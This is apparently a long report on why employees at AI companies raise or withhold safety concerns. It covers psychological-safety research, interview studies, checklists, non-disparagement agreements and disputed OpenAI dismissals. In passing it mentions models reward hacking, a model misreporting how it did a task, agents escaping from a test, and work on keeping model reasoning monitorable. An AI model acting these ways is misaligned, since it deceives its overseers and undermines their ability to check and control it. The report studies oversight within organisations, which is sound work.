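Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan found in 2021 that how much people speak up depends more on whether they think they can make a difference, while how much they deliberately hold back depends more on psychological safety. Morrison's 2023 review of research on voice also distinguishes the danger of speaking up from its likely usefulness. Reducing fear may therefore stop people from hiding things without making them volunteer much.

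Edmondson had tested a similar idea at the furniture manufacturer, where she measured members' confidence in their team's ability as well as their psychological safety. When members rated their own learning behaviour, confidence did not help predict the ratings once she controlled for psychological safety. When the outside managers rated it, both helped predict the ratings. She asked members whether "this team can do anything we set out to accomplish", not whether anyone in authority would listen, so she tested futility only indirectly.

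*Speaking Up and Taking Action* (Bahadurzada, Kerrissey and Edmondson, 2024) used repeated surveys of 14,943 health workers who dealt with patients. Psychological safety was associated with improvements in safety, and the link was stronger where staff saw problems as something to solve together. This fits the idea that people need somebody to work on what they report, although better safety may also have made staff more optimistic about solving problems.

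The OpenAI employees who emailed executives about weak monitoring were evidently willing to speak up, so a more welcoming team would not have changed the answer they received.

### Safe teams in unsafe companies

Psychological safety varies from team to team and, as Edmondson told Harvard Magazine, depends heavily on particular doctors and nurse managers. This limits how much it can help a warning get beyond the team. Suppose that, of the evaluator's 5% chance of punishment, 1 percentage point comes from her colleagues and 4 from a vice-president who wants to launch on time. If her team became perfectly safe, her expected loss would fall from 15 to 12, which is still more than the expected benefit of 10. She might therefore tell her colleagues about her concerns but leave them out of any report that the vice-president will read.

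Her team lead also belongs to the group of managers who meet the vice-president each week, and may feel much less safe there. Surveys seldom show this difference. Montgomery and colleagues observed that nobody knows which team people have in mind when they answer Edmondson's questions.

Even members of the same team only partly share the belief. At the furniture manufacturer, 39% of the variation in individuals' answers about psychological safety was between teams, which is high for a survey of this kind, and the other 61% was within teams. A team with a good average score may include a contractor or new graduate who feels far less safe than the others and who may be the one reading the transcripts.

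The members of a psychologically safe team can also all miss the same problem. Edmondson cites research by Stasser and Titus showing that groups spend most of their discussions on information everybody already has, and that members tend not to mention what only they know. She also cites a study in which people who knew one another well were less inclined to conform and to suppress unusual information, so closeness does not always make this worse. But candour helps only if somebody recognises the problem. A team that assumes strange model behaviour is ordinary reward hacking can discuss it freely and never report it to anyone outside the team.

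### What happens when someone tries to change it

Most of the findings above come from observational comparisons of people or teams, including Edmondson's two studies, the Japanese hospital data and nearly all of the evidence that Frazier and colleagues combined. These comparisons show that psychological safety and speaking up tend to go together, at least when people describe their own behaviour, but they cannot show how many more reports a company would receive if it made its teams psychologically safer.

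Wider reviews of health care have the same weakness. Grailey, Murray and colleagues (2021) reviewed 62 papers in *The presence and potential impact of psychological safety in the healthcare setting*. In ten of them, researchers inferred that low psychological safety harmed patients, and in nine they showed a significant relationship between psychological safety and team performance. *The Role of Nurse Managers in Promoting Psychological Safety* (2026) links a lack of psychological safety with silence, underreporting and hiding errors. This agrees with what Edmondson inferred thirty years earlier, but it is still an association.

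The radiation study's result on psychological safety is still a correlation, because the researchers did not assign staff to safe or unsafe teams. The study resembles an experiment in that everyone read the same five incidents, which let the researchers show that people were readier to report near misses that came closer to causing harm. The study also measured only what people said they would do. Montgomery and colleagues point out that intentions to report errors often do not lead to actual reports, even in teaching hospitals.

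Attempts to get people to speak up have had disappointing results. A 2021 review by Jones and colleagues covered such programmes for health workers, and Montgomery and colleagues summarise these efforts as "not succeeding". This may be because many programmes train employees to be braver without changing how likely they are to be punished or how likely it is that someone will act on their concerns.

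Ridley and colleagues gave teamwork training to heart and chest operating room staff, and surveyed 73 of them at the start and 68 after six and twelve months. The team's overall psychological safety did not change significantly, although staff said in daily ratings that they felt more comfortable speaking up. Errors seemed to fall, but staff did not report significantly more of them. The researchers suspected that staff had begun to resolve minor errors by talking to one another and no longer saw any point in filing a report. That may have been good for the patient being treated, but it would have left the hospital without a record that could show the same error recurring in other operating rooms.

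## What do studies of AI practitioners say about speaking up?

Studies of people who build AI systems have mostly relied on interviews about which concerns they raise at work and which they keep to themselves. These concerns usually come under responsible AI, a broad label for work on fairness, privacy, transparency and similar matters. A typical concern is that a product treats some group of customers badly, rather than that a model has misreported how it did a task.

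Interviews are an awkward way to study speaking up, because people raise concerns in groups and an interviewee is alone with a researcher. Observation is also difficult, because companies seldom let outsiders watch such discussions. Many of the teams that Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) approached for *Power and Play* were reluctant to give them access. The researchers instead asked existing teams to discuss invented products in a card game, then interviewed the players separately about how the game had differed from discussions at work.

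### A card game about what could go wrong

Sixteen people took part. Five belonged to a team building AI-enabled hardware that observes and helps factory workers, three to a team that reviews the ethics of the same company's products, and four to a research team at a media streaming company. The other four were activists who raise awareness of policing and prison technology in their city. Their group was less hierarchical than the companies, which gave the researchers a comparison. All four groups had discussed AI ethics before.

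Wendy Ju and Nikolas Martelaro created the game, *What Could Go Wrong?*. Martelaro also co-wrote the study. In each round, the group draws a card naming an automated technology, such as autonomous food delivery. All the players but one then choose a card from their hands that names a type of user, an event or an odd circumstance ("blind user", "random crashes", "locusts"). The remaining player leads a discussion of what could go wrong in these combinations and picks a winner. The groups played for an hour and a half and completed three to eight rounds. Fifteen of the sixteen players then gave interviews averaging 34 minutes.

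Widder and colleagues asked what gives people a "license to critique". They took the term from Christensen and colleagues, who studied environmental standards in companies and argued that a standard makes some criticisms legitimate and implicitly rules out the rest. A license to critique is permission to raise concerns that no standard lists, and Christensen and colleagues thought companies had to create it deliberately. It differs slightly from psychological safety. An engineer may be sure that nobody would humiliate her for questioning the wording of a privacy notice, but still feel that she has no standing to ask whether the company should build the product.

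### What people kept out of ordinary meetings

Some of the players held back to protect their reputations. A woman on the hardware team had heard that she was "too negative at work", and was trying to save her disagreements for the issues she felt most strongly about. A member of the ethics review team thought she needed a "significant enough concern" before starting a conversation. An employee at the streaming company said it was hard to criticise a new technology in large meetings where colleagues greeted it with thumbs-up symbols and a stream of excited messages.

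None of these people described a threat. Saving objections for serious matters is sensible because colleagues have limited attention, but it requires already knowing which matters are serious. The evaluator could hardly tell that from six odd transcripts.

Teams also set concerns aside as "out of scope". When a colleague at the streaming company brought up the climate impact of large language models, the response was roughly that management had told everyone to use them. Engineers there sometimes dismissed a possible harm as an "edge case" that would never happen. Discussions moved quickly to technical fixes, which left little time for problems that couldn't be fixed technically. On the hardware team, one man said that ethics was the job of a specialist committee and a designated teammate. A colleague called this kind of compartmentalisation "a huge problem".

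Widder and colleagues describe scope as a softer way to dismiss criticism, because the person who invokes it does not have to argue that the concern is wrong. That is a fair description of some of these exchanges, but a team that tests recommendation algorithms can't do much about its company's carbon emissions. A launch manager could truthfully tell the evaluator that a model's false summaries are outside the scope of a coding test. This is a referral if the manager also names the team that handles them. Otherwise it is a dismissal, and her concern goes no further even though everyone was polite and nobody was afraid.

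What people said also depended on who was listening. During the game, an employee of the streaming company mentioned the surveillance software on staff laptops, but she would not have done so with managers present. A woman without an engineering background said that when an engineer with 20 years at the company seemed to be wrong, she wondered whether the mistake was hers. Another player discussed privacy and fairness with her whole group but talked about AI replacing workers only with colleagues she thought would be interested.

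The ethics review team is a counterexample. Its manager played alongside the others, and one member said she did not think anyone censored themselves. Reviewing ethics was their job, which probably made criticism feel less disloyal. One team of three is weak evidence, but it suggests that a manager's presence does not always silence people.

### From the game back to work

During the game, after someone drew the "random crashes" card, a member of the hardware team told his colleagues that he had once worked on a robot that killed its operator. He had never mentioned it before, although they built physical systems together and often discussed safety. Nothing in the study suggests that he had been afraid to. It may never have come up in meetings about the current product.

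Players spoke freely largely because nothing was at stake. A member of the ethics review team had seen the same thing in training sessions, where people talked openly about imaginary products but became defensive when discussing their own. Another player complained that even good team conversations rarely led to anything the team could put into practice. One player said the session had shown her "who my allies are in this fight", and Widder and colleagues concluded that games may help people find allies but are unlikely to change products directly.

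Widder and colleagues based these conclusions on what players expected to happen. They did not follow up months later to see whether any product had changed or whether the new allies had backed one another in a meeting. The players had also agreed to spend 90 minutes discussing AI ethics, so they were probably more willing to talk about it than most of their colleagues. However, one of the researchers had helped to invent the game, so the team's doubts about its usefulness are unlikely to come from hostility to it.

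### Promoting ethics without authority

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of whom had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. It calls such employees "ethics entrepreneurs" because they could not order changes and had to win colleagues over one at a time. Most colleagues were friendly and said they wanted to help, but problems arose when a recommendation would take time. Sam (a pseudonym), who had worked at a large technology company, felt "this pressure to get this thing out" but met no hostility. Product managers controlled the schedule and much of the money, and they often consulted the ethics staff only after engineers had trained the model, when changes were most expensive.

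Ali and colleagues also spoke to a director outside the ethics teams, who said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team. He said the company was so well managed that "issues like that rarely surface", but academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. He may have believed what he said, because a manager who hears of no problems can easily conclude that there are none, especially if nobody in his reporting line has any reason to look for them.

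Performance measures made it harder to argue for a change. Companies judged teams by a few headline figures, such as revenue or monthly users, and ethics staff struggled to produce comparable ones. James, a doctoral student who interned at a company that depended on keeping users engaged, had to look for proof that harm linked to the platform would cost more than the lost engagement. He never saw evidence that strong. The product stayed as it was in the meantime, so the burden of proof fell on whoever wanted to slow it down, the reverse of OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alerts.

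A focus on numbers could also cut a discussion short. When one interviewee suggested that engineers use software to compare a model's performance across groups of people, the engineers asked what score they had to reach, 80% or 85%. Often there was no such threshold, because what counted as fair depended on the product's purpose.

James had three bosses during his three-month internship. He could not find out what others had already tried, so he risked repeating their failed projects. Frequent reorganisation particularly harms people who rely on persuasion, because they lose their connection to a team when the engineer they know leaves it. A formal right to review the team's product would still apply after she left.

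*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier stage of the same work, based on interviews with 26 people at 19 organisations, mostly in late 2019. Eleven of the 26 did their responsible AI work as volunteers on top of their official jobs. Some volunteers found possible bias in models that were about to go into use, and in several cases only these results persuaded the company to set up a full-time team. Volunteers sometimes risked promotion to do this work, and many had trouble explaining it in their performance reviews. Many interviewees said that colleagues could treat the subject as taboo, and one recalled that the first response to a concern was often "Whose job is this?"

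Most of these organisations acted only under outside pressure, particularly from the press. Staff learned to use this by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, found out. One interviewee took screenshots of a system's worst results and sent them to influential colleagues. Screenshots let senior people see the behaviour itself, whereas a written summary can be softened on its way to them. But this approach depends on one employee being willing to send the screenshots.

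Rakova and colleagues then looked at how to make such efforts less dependent on individuals. Some organisations had begun to review systems before release, involve their lawyers and train staff to recognise problems. At a machine-learning conference, the researchers asked 13 groups of four to six people to redesign an imaginary company. The resulting recommendations included better communication within and between levels of the organisation, and the ability to veto a product at several levels.

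A veto would make speaking up less futile, since a person who can stop a launch does not need others to act on her objection. It would also cause more mistaken delays. If five people each independently have a 5% chance of wrongly blocking a launch, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The conference groups did not have to deal with the delays, and the people who chose to attend the session were already interested in responsible AI.

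### Who bears the risk

When no procedure requires anyone to raise a concern, raising one is a personal choice, and the person who does it may suffer for it. Sam told Ali and colleagues that being loud about slowing a product down was risky. Dave had started the AI ethics work at his previous employer and left partly because of the strain. He realised that he would be the one to see any serious problem around a launch, and that he would probably have to become a whistleblower, with no protection. He also thought that the people companies were asking to tell a team to cancel its launch were "not senior enough to be making those decisions".

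Interviewees said speaking up was riskiest for people from marginalised groups. Ayesha, a Black doctoral student who had worked at several technology companies, said the people most committed to the work often came from such groups, partly because they had experienced discrimination themselves. She felt she had to speak up whenever she thought something terrible was happening. Some replies she received in professional settings reminded her of racist and misogynist internet forums, and she felt obliged to respond diplomatically.

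An employee who notices more problems has more occasions to speak up, and each occasion may also be more dangerous for her than for a colleague, so the two disadvantages compound. If one employee raises two concerns a year, with a 5% chance of punishment each time, she has about a 10% chance of being punished at least once that year. The chance rises to about 39% for an employee who raises six concerns with an 8% chance of punishment each time. These figures are invented, because Ali and colleagues did not measure how often anyone suffered retaliation. Olson and colleagues found that people from marginalised groups reported ethical concerns about software more often than others did, which gives some support to the first half of the argument.

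An earlier study by Widder and three colleagues, *It's about power* (2023), examined software engineers' concerns. According to the card-game study's summary, engineers had little ability to raise concerns beyond a very narrow range, often lacked the power to resolve them and could feel isolated. *It's about power* argued that ethics training should help people to identify problems and also to build collective power to act on them.

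The argument about power fits the OpenAI employees who warned executives about weak monitoring, since a course on spotting problems would not have helped them. It fits less well with the team that saw the message board in May 2026, because more power would not have helped its members recognise the danger or know whom to tell. The argument is probably strongest for product fairness, where the main kinds of harm have been known for years, and weaker for behaviour that nobody has seen before.

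### Checklists

Listing a concern on an official form can make it safer to raise. Madaio and colleagues worked with practitioners on an AI fairness checklist in 2020. Some feared that pressing fairness issues openly would hurt their careers or get them labelled troublemakers. A checklist could "empower individual advocates", because an employee who asks about a listed item is following procedure. She does not have to justify raising it, and a colleague who objects has to dispute the form's requirements.

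The same list may make concerns that aren't on it harder to raise. At the streaming company in the card-game study, one employee said that internal tools focused on specific questions, such as whether a system used protected demographic information, more than on its wider effects on society. Christensen and colleagues had identified several ways this happens with environmental standards. The people who write a standard have past problems in mind, they may make it so detailed that completing it looks like a seal of approval, and it can become a routine that is hard to change. Keyes and colleagues made the point satirically in 2019 by describing an algorithm that met the usual tests of fairness, accountability and transparency but was designed to turn old people into nutritious slurry.

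A checklist can have both effects at once. Suppose that without a checklist, staff raise 40% of their concerns, whatever the subject. With one, they raise 80% of the concerns it lists and 20% of the others. If the list covers 60% of all concerns, the share they raise increases from 40% to 56%. At these rates, the checklist increases the total as long as it covers more than a third of concerns. But staff now raise unlisted concerns half as often as before, and a manager who sees more reports has no reason to suspect this.

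For an AI developer, the concerns that a checklist leaves out may be the most important ones, because new models behave in new ways. The testers who found GPT-4o slightly off faced a similar problem, since no release test measured sycophancy. Widder and colleagues did not compare teams with and without a checklist. Their interviews show that some people found official questions narrow, but do not show that those people would have raised more concerns without them.

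The preamble to Microsoft's 2020 fairness checklist said that completing it would not guarantee fairness and that its items were meant to prompt discussion. Widder and colleagues doubt that a disclaimer is enough, and suggest building in something unpredictable, as the cards did. Ali and colleagues' interviewees had mixed feelings about checklists. They did not expect one to fix a product by itself, but thought it could alert expert reviewers who would then talk to the team. A few worked at companies where a compulsory assessment early in development could send a sensitive product to a committee, and they generally liked this.

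Use of checklists has grown. Earlier studies found that teams rarely used them day to day. According to a 2026 review by Deng and colleagues, Madaio and colleagues found in 2024 that data scientists and product managers were adapting checklist items to their own work. The review also found that many practitioners worry that people will fill in forms without thinking when they are short of time. A checklist can then do harm, because others can take a completed form as a sign that someone has considered the problem.

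### More awareness, little more support

Between 2019 and 2022, studies often found developers who had never considered fairness or transparency relevant to their work. Deng and colleagues report that since 2023 practitioners have been much more aware of these issues, including practitioners with no official responsibility for them. Comparisons between studies are uncertain because each recruited different people, but Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they also described a shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

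Employer support has not kept pace with employees' growing awareness of problems. More than 120 of the 161 papers, from the earliest studies to those of 2025, mention that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Leaders often resist when the work would cost money or delay a launch, and some practitioners said that colleagues avoided it for that reason. Start-ups have even less time and money for it than large companies. If more employees recognise problems while managers remain about as likely to act as before, more employees will raise concerns in vain. Growing awareness could therefore lead more of them to see speaking up as futile, although none of these studies measured that.

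Outside auditors report similar experiences. Ali and colleagues cite a survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that the client did not carry out. This figure includes auditors who had this happen only once, so it does not mean that companies ignore 80% of audit findings.

*Ethics Practices in AI Development* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer, 2025), one of the larger recent surveys, covered 414 people in 43 countries in August and September 2024. The researchers recruited 276 through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and the rest through online forums and social media. About three-quarters had experience of developing AI. Of these, 68% said they considered ethical principles "often" or "always" in their work, and 12% "rarely" or "never".

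The survey asked people how often they considered ethics, not whether they told anyone about a problem, so its results, though more encouraging than the interviews, don't show that people speak up. People also tend to give answers that reflect well on them. Baldwin and colleagues tried to limit this by leaving the word "ethics" out of their recruitment material, but respondents could see the topic once they reached the questions.

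A respondent's role accounted for about 16% of the variation in how often people considered ethical principles, but only about 3% of the variation in how familiar they were with them. This suggests that the norms of a job affect how often people consider principles they already know. Most of the variation was still between people in the same kind of job. Respondents who were more familiar with laws and official frameworks, such as the European Union's AI Act, also reported considering ethics more often, but they rated themselves on both.

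Several survey answers suggest that concerns could get lost between teams. The survey asked managers who was mainly responsible for making sure that staff followed ethical principles, and let them choose more than one answer. 64% of managers chose the development team and 64% chose upper management, while 43% chose the ethics committee and 43% the legal team. Sharing responsibility can be healthy, but an employee with a concern still needs to know whom to tell. Only a third of the dozen security and privacy specialists who answered said that their companies had them work with AI developers to identify risks.

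### Who is missing from these studies

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many refused because of non-disclosure agreements, advice from company lawyers or worries about privacy, and four of those who agreed would not be recorded. Rakova and colleagues recorded only 11 of their 26 interviews. The studies may therefore miss people with the most to hide or lose, and people with a grievance may be especially keen to talk.

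Selection of this kind can push the results in either direction. Let *p* be the share of all practitioners who have kept quiet about a serious concern, and suppose that they are *r* times as likely as other practitioners to agree to an interview. Their expected share of the interviews is

*pr* / (*pr* + 1 − *p*)

Interview studies are much better at showing how people come to hold back concerns than at showing how many do, because people who kept quiet may be more or less willing to be interviewed than others. If 30% of practitioners kept quiet, interviewers will find about 46% when those people are twice as willing to talk as the rest, and about 18% when they are half as willing. Interviewing more people in the same way would not remove the error.

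The samples are also skewed by region and employer. Only nine of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed included participants from Asia, and the companies in Ali and colleagues' study each had at least about 6,000 employees. Most of the literature also predates the systems that now worry safety researchers. Evaluators at frontier companies may find it easier to speak up than these interviewees did, because looking for problems is clearly their job. But their findings may be harder to explain, since there may be no agreed name for what the model did.

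Data annotators, who label the examples that developers use to train and test models, find it particularly hard to raise concerns. Many work for outside suppliers under tight deadlines. Deng and colleagues found several studies in which annotators had few ways to tell the developer that its labelling instructions might be biased. Improving psychological safety among the developer's own engineers would not give annotators more ways to report such problems.

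Hardly any of this research measures concealment directly, because researchers would have to compare what employees knew with what they reported, and few companies would let outsiders see both. The plainest admission comes from an AI researcher who answered an open question from Baldwin and colleagues about the ethics statements that accompany research papers. "Honestly I lie," the researcher wrote, explaining that the statement was always a variation on the same two sentences saying that the work posed no risk. The researcher's stated reason was that the statement was an annoyance and nobody considered the actual risk, rather than fear of punishment.

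## How do dismissals, contracts and equity affect willingness to speak?

An employee deciding whether to raise a concern can rarely calculate her chance of punishment, so she looks at what happened to other people. A chilling effect is a drop in others' willingness to speak after they see what happened to someone who did. In October 2026, OpenAI's staff had an ambiguous example after the company dismissed three colleagues working on safety and disclosed very little about why.

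### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, one of the two outside groups that examined it. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes Wang as a programme manager on the safety team. A week later, each of the three described on X the reason OpenAI had given for the dismissal.

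Korbak wrote that he learned in a meeting with the head of safety that the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. The only reason he heard was the way he had communicated with METR, though he wrote that talking to METR was his job. He said he received nothing in writing and no details of what he had done or when.

Balesni gave a similar account of his exit call. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes him as saying he had lost OpenAI's trust for "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. He had been working with other developers on commitments to keep models monitorable, meaning that people can check what a model is doing by reading its written reasoning. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies,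 Korbak and colleagues said Balesni had coordinated this work with board members and top executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had permission to use the account for recruiting, asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, and found that it had not. Her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. According to the letter, she told the executive within minutes. If that is the whole story, her dismissal could harm internal reporting more than the other two dismissals, because colleagues would learn that admitting a mistake can lead to dismissal.

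OpenAI gave a different account. When the news broke, it said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said that an investigation had found breaches of clear policies and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR that the three had broken policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also released a memo in which an unnamed research leader told staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI did not specify the policies, the information involved or who had received it.

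These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers were describing what OpenAI told them, while OpenAI was describing what it says it found. A manager in a short exit meeting may mention only one episode from a longer list, possibly on a lawyer's advice. However, if OpenAI had such a list, it could have shown each person their own entries privately.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reports that OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research, the other outside group that examined the break-in. An employer could reasonably worry about disappearing messages, since they leave no record to check. But many people who work on security use the setting out of habit,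 and it does not show that anyone sent anything confidential. Messages that might have cleared the researchers, or proved OpenAI right, may also no longer exist.

Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 29 October. They asked him to say by 13 November what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers", which does not quite match the researchers' own accounts. Korbak and Balesni say their outside contacts were part of their jobs, and Wang describes an accident.

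Neither side had proved its case by the end of October. OpenAI had not shown that the researchers broke a rule that existed at the time. The researchers say in their letter that the company was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation during the investigation itself. They had not shown that their views on safety were the real reason for their dismissal. Both sides could be partly right, because a company may find a genuine breach after looking for one only among its critics. If an ordinary researcher has a 5% chance of committing a minor breach of an information policy each month, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%, so a determined investigator could find grounds to dismiss nearly half the staff. The best evidence would be how OpenAI treated employees who had done the same things but had not criticised the company.

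The letter also says that the dismissals and the rumours that followed had made former colleagues afraid to speak. One rumour concerned a board-level memo that somebody had shared, which the three say OpenAI never raised with them. They also denied being the source of an article in The Information about supposed new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They presumably still hear from friends at OpenAI, but no published survey or count of reports shows whether staff there spoke up less.

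### What colleagues can infer from an unexplained dismissal

Colleagues who know none of the details can still change their minds about the company, and Bayes' rule shows by how much. Suppose an employee hears of a dismissal and initially thinks there is a 20% chance that it was retaliation. She also thinks that a company would give no convincing explanation 90% of the time if it was retaliating, and 50% of the time if it had a legitimate reason. When no explanation comes, the probability of retaliation becomes

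(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.58 ≈ 31%

A convincing explanation would have reduced it to (0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8), or about 5%. These numbers are illustrative, but the gap between 31% and 5% gives some idea of how much silence can harm an employer that did nothing wrong.

The change matters if it alters what she does next. Suppose she has a problem to report and, like the evaluator, values action at 100 and counts punishment as a loss of 300. She thinks there is a 20% chance managers will act, so the expected benefit of reporting is 20. She puts her own chance of punishment at 20% if the dismissal was retaliation and 1% if it was not.

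| What she knows | Chance it was retaliation | Her chance of punishment | Expected loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that a dismissal took place | 20% | 4.8% | 14.4 | Speaks |
| The company has not explained it | 31% | 6.9% | 20.7 | Silent |
| The company has explained it convincingly | 5% | 1.9% | 5.7 | Speaks |

In the middle row, the employee still sees a 69% chance that the company had a legitimate reason, so she is neither paranoid nor hostile to her employer. A company can therefore discourage staff from speaking up without having retaliated against anyone, and evidence that staff have gone quiet would not prove retaliation.

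An explanation helps a listener judge whether a dismissal was retaliation only if a retaliating company would find it hard to give. Any company could say "They mishandled sensitive information" just as easily whether or not it had retaliated, so that explanation should barely change a careful listener's estimate. Silence from a company that never explains dismissals is also uninformative, because it is equally likely whether or not the company retaliated, and the estimate stays at 20%. The most suspicious pattern is an employer that usually explains departures and suddenly stops.

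Colleagues should also treat the three dismissals mostly as one observation, because OpenAI appears to have dealt with them together, and a company that decides to say little about one will probably say little about the others. Someone who applied the rule once for each person would go from 20% to 31%, then 45%, then 59%, which overstates the evidence. Colleagues in a worried office may do this anyway.

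Dismissals can discourage employees from speaking even if they don't suspect retaliation. Korbak and colleagues wrote that if conduct that seemed normal in September led to dismissal in October, everyone at OpenAI "is left guessing where the line is". Even an employee who believes the company's account does not know which conversations it forbids. She may avoid outside safety groups but still tell her manager about problems as freely as before. Wang warned that both were risky, writing that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders could be next. The known facts fit a chilling effect on outside contact better, since two of the three say they lost their jobs over such contact.

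### Why employers say little and guard secrets

Employers have good reasons for keeping quiet about a dismissal. A dismissed employee has a right to some privacy, and may not want future employers to read a list of alleged offences. Anything the company says can become evidence in a lawsuit over the dismissal or the basis of a defamation claim, so lawyers usually advise a short statement. A full account could also reveal the secret the company was trying to protect, or identify the colleague who reported the breach, giving that colleague reason to regret having used an internal reporting channel too.

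Privacy is a weaker reason for withholding the details of a dismissal once the employees have published their own accounts and, as Balesni did, invited the company to write to them with specific concerns. Privacy does not justify withholding those details from the person dismissed. Legal risk is still some reason to withhold them, because an early written list commits the company to allegations it may later have to prove.

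Protecting an AI company's secrets may matter for safety as well as profit. A description of how agents escaped from a test could help someone else's agents do the same, and details of a training method could help a competitor catch up and increase the pressure to hurry. An AI company that never punished leaks would struggle to protect its models from theft. Reuters reported that OpenAI employees had complained that security was too lax, and those employees would have little basis for objecting in principle to strict rules on information.

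Safety researchers often need to discuss unpublished results with outsiders, though, since much of the relevant expertise is at other companies and small nonprofit groups. A vague information policy therefore puts them at greater risk than most staff. In its memo, OpenAI said it "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations, one of which was to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would protect the company's secrets better than leaving each researcher to guess what is allowed.

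### Earlier disputes

Google faced a similar dispute in December 2020 over Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team. Managers had told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the Google authors' names. She set conditions and said that if Google did not meet them, she would agree on a date to leave. Google treated this as a resignation and ended her employment immediately, but she maintained that she had been fired. The company said the paper had not met its standard for publication. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest. In February 2021 Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential documents out of the company. Mitchell had been collecting evidence about how Google had treated Gebru.

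OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. He said he had written a memo criticising the company's security and shared it with board members. He also said OpenAI later dismissed him for sending a planning document to outside researchers, which he considered harmless. In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi stressed that this was only Aschenbrenner's account and that OpenAI had not replied after more than a week. The company later said that his security concerns had not led to his departure.

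In February 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president for product policy, the previous month. She had opposed a planned ChatGPT feature for erotic conversations. OpenAI told her she was dismissed for sex discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". The company said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. The public evidence does not show who was right, so it would be unfair to treat the dismissal as a known case of retaliation.

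An employee who remembers these disputes may start out thinking there is well over a 20% chance that the next colleague to leave suddenly was dismissed for raising concerns. That is not entirely rational, because people hear about contested dismissals of critics and almost never about uncontested ones. The similarities between the cases also fit two explanations equally well. Employers may be using information policies as a pretext for dismissing critics, or people who care strongly about safety may be more willing to break such policies when they think it matters.

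### Non-disparagement agreements and equity

Contracts can discourage criticism without anyone losing a job. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that forbade them ever to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Much of their pay had come as units that entitled them to a share of future profits. Under the company's documents, those who did not sign within sixty days could lose even their vested units, which they had already earned. OpenAI could also exclude former staff from the occasional sales that let them turn units into cash.

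Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement and believed at the time that he was giving up about 85% of his family's wealth. Few people would do that to keep the right to make a criticism they might never want to make. Even a small risk of losing equity can deter people from speaking. A former employee with equity worth $2 million, who thinks a public criticism carries a 5% chance of losing it, faces an expected loss of $100,000.

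After Vox revealed the terms in May 2024, Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested units and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents signed by Altman that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested units. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units and released them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless the promise was mutual.

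OpenAI never used the power, but it may not have needed to if the threat alone was enough to keep people quiet. The secrecy clause also misled people who had signed nothing. A new recruit who noticed that former employees rarely criticised the company might have concluded that they had little to complain about, when some were not free to speak.

Withdrawing the terms left other financial reasons for silence, which don't depend on a contract clause about criticism. At most technology companies, dismissed employees lose any equity that has not yet vested, which can be worth several years' salary. Those who keep their shares lose money if their warning lowers the company's value, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026. But once employees can sell their shares, equity may make them more willing to speak, because someone who has already banked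 a few million dollars can afford to be dismissed.

### The "Right to Warn"

In June 2024, soon after OpenAI withdrew the agreements, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat reprinted in *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. The signatories asked companies to commit to four things: no agreements that forbid criticism over risks; an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body; a culture of open criticism; and no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed".

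The last request is the hardest to accept. One employee would decide that the other processes had failed, possibly because she had lost an argument, and the company could not make the information secret again. The signatories partly met this objection by accepting that people should use an adequate internal process first and avoid releasing secrets unnecessarily. They argued that employees were among the few people able to hold the companies to account, since governments knew little about what happened inside them. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal conduct, while many AI risks were not yet illegal.

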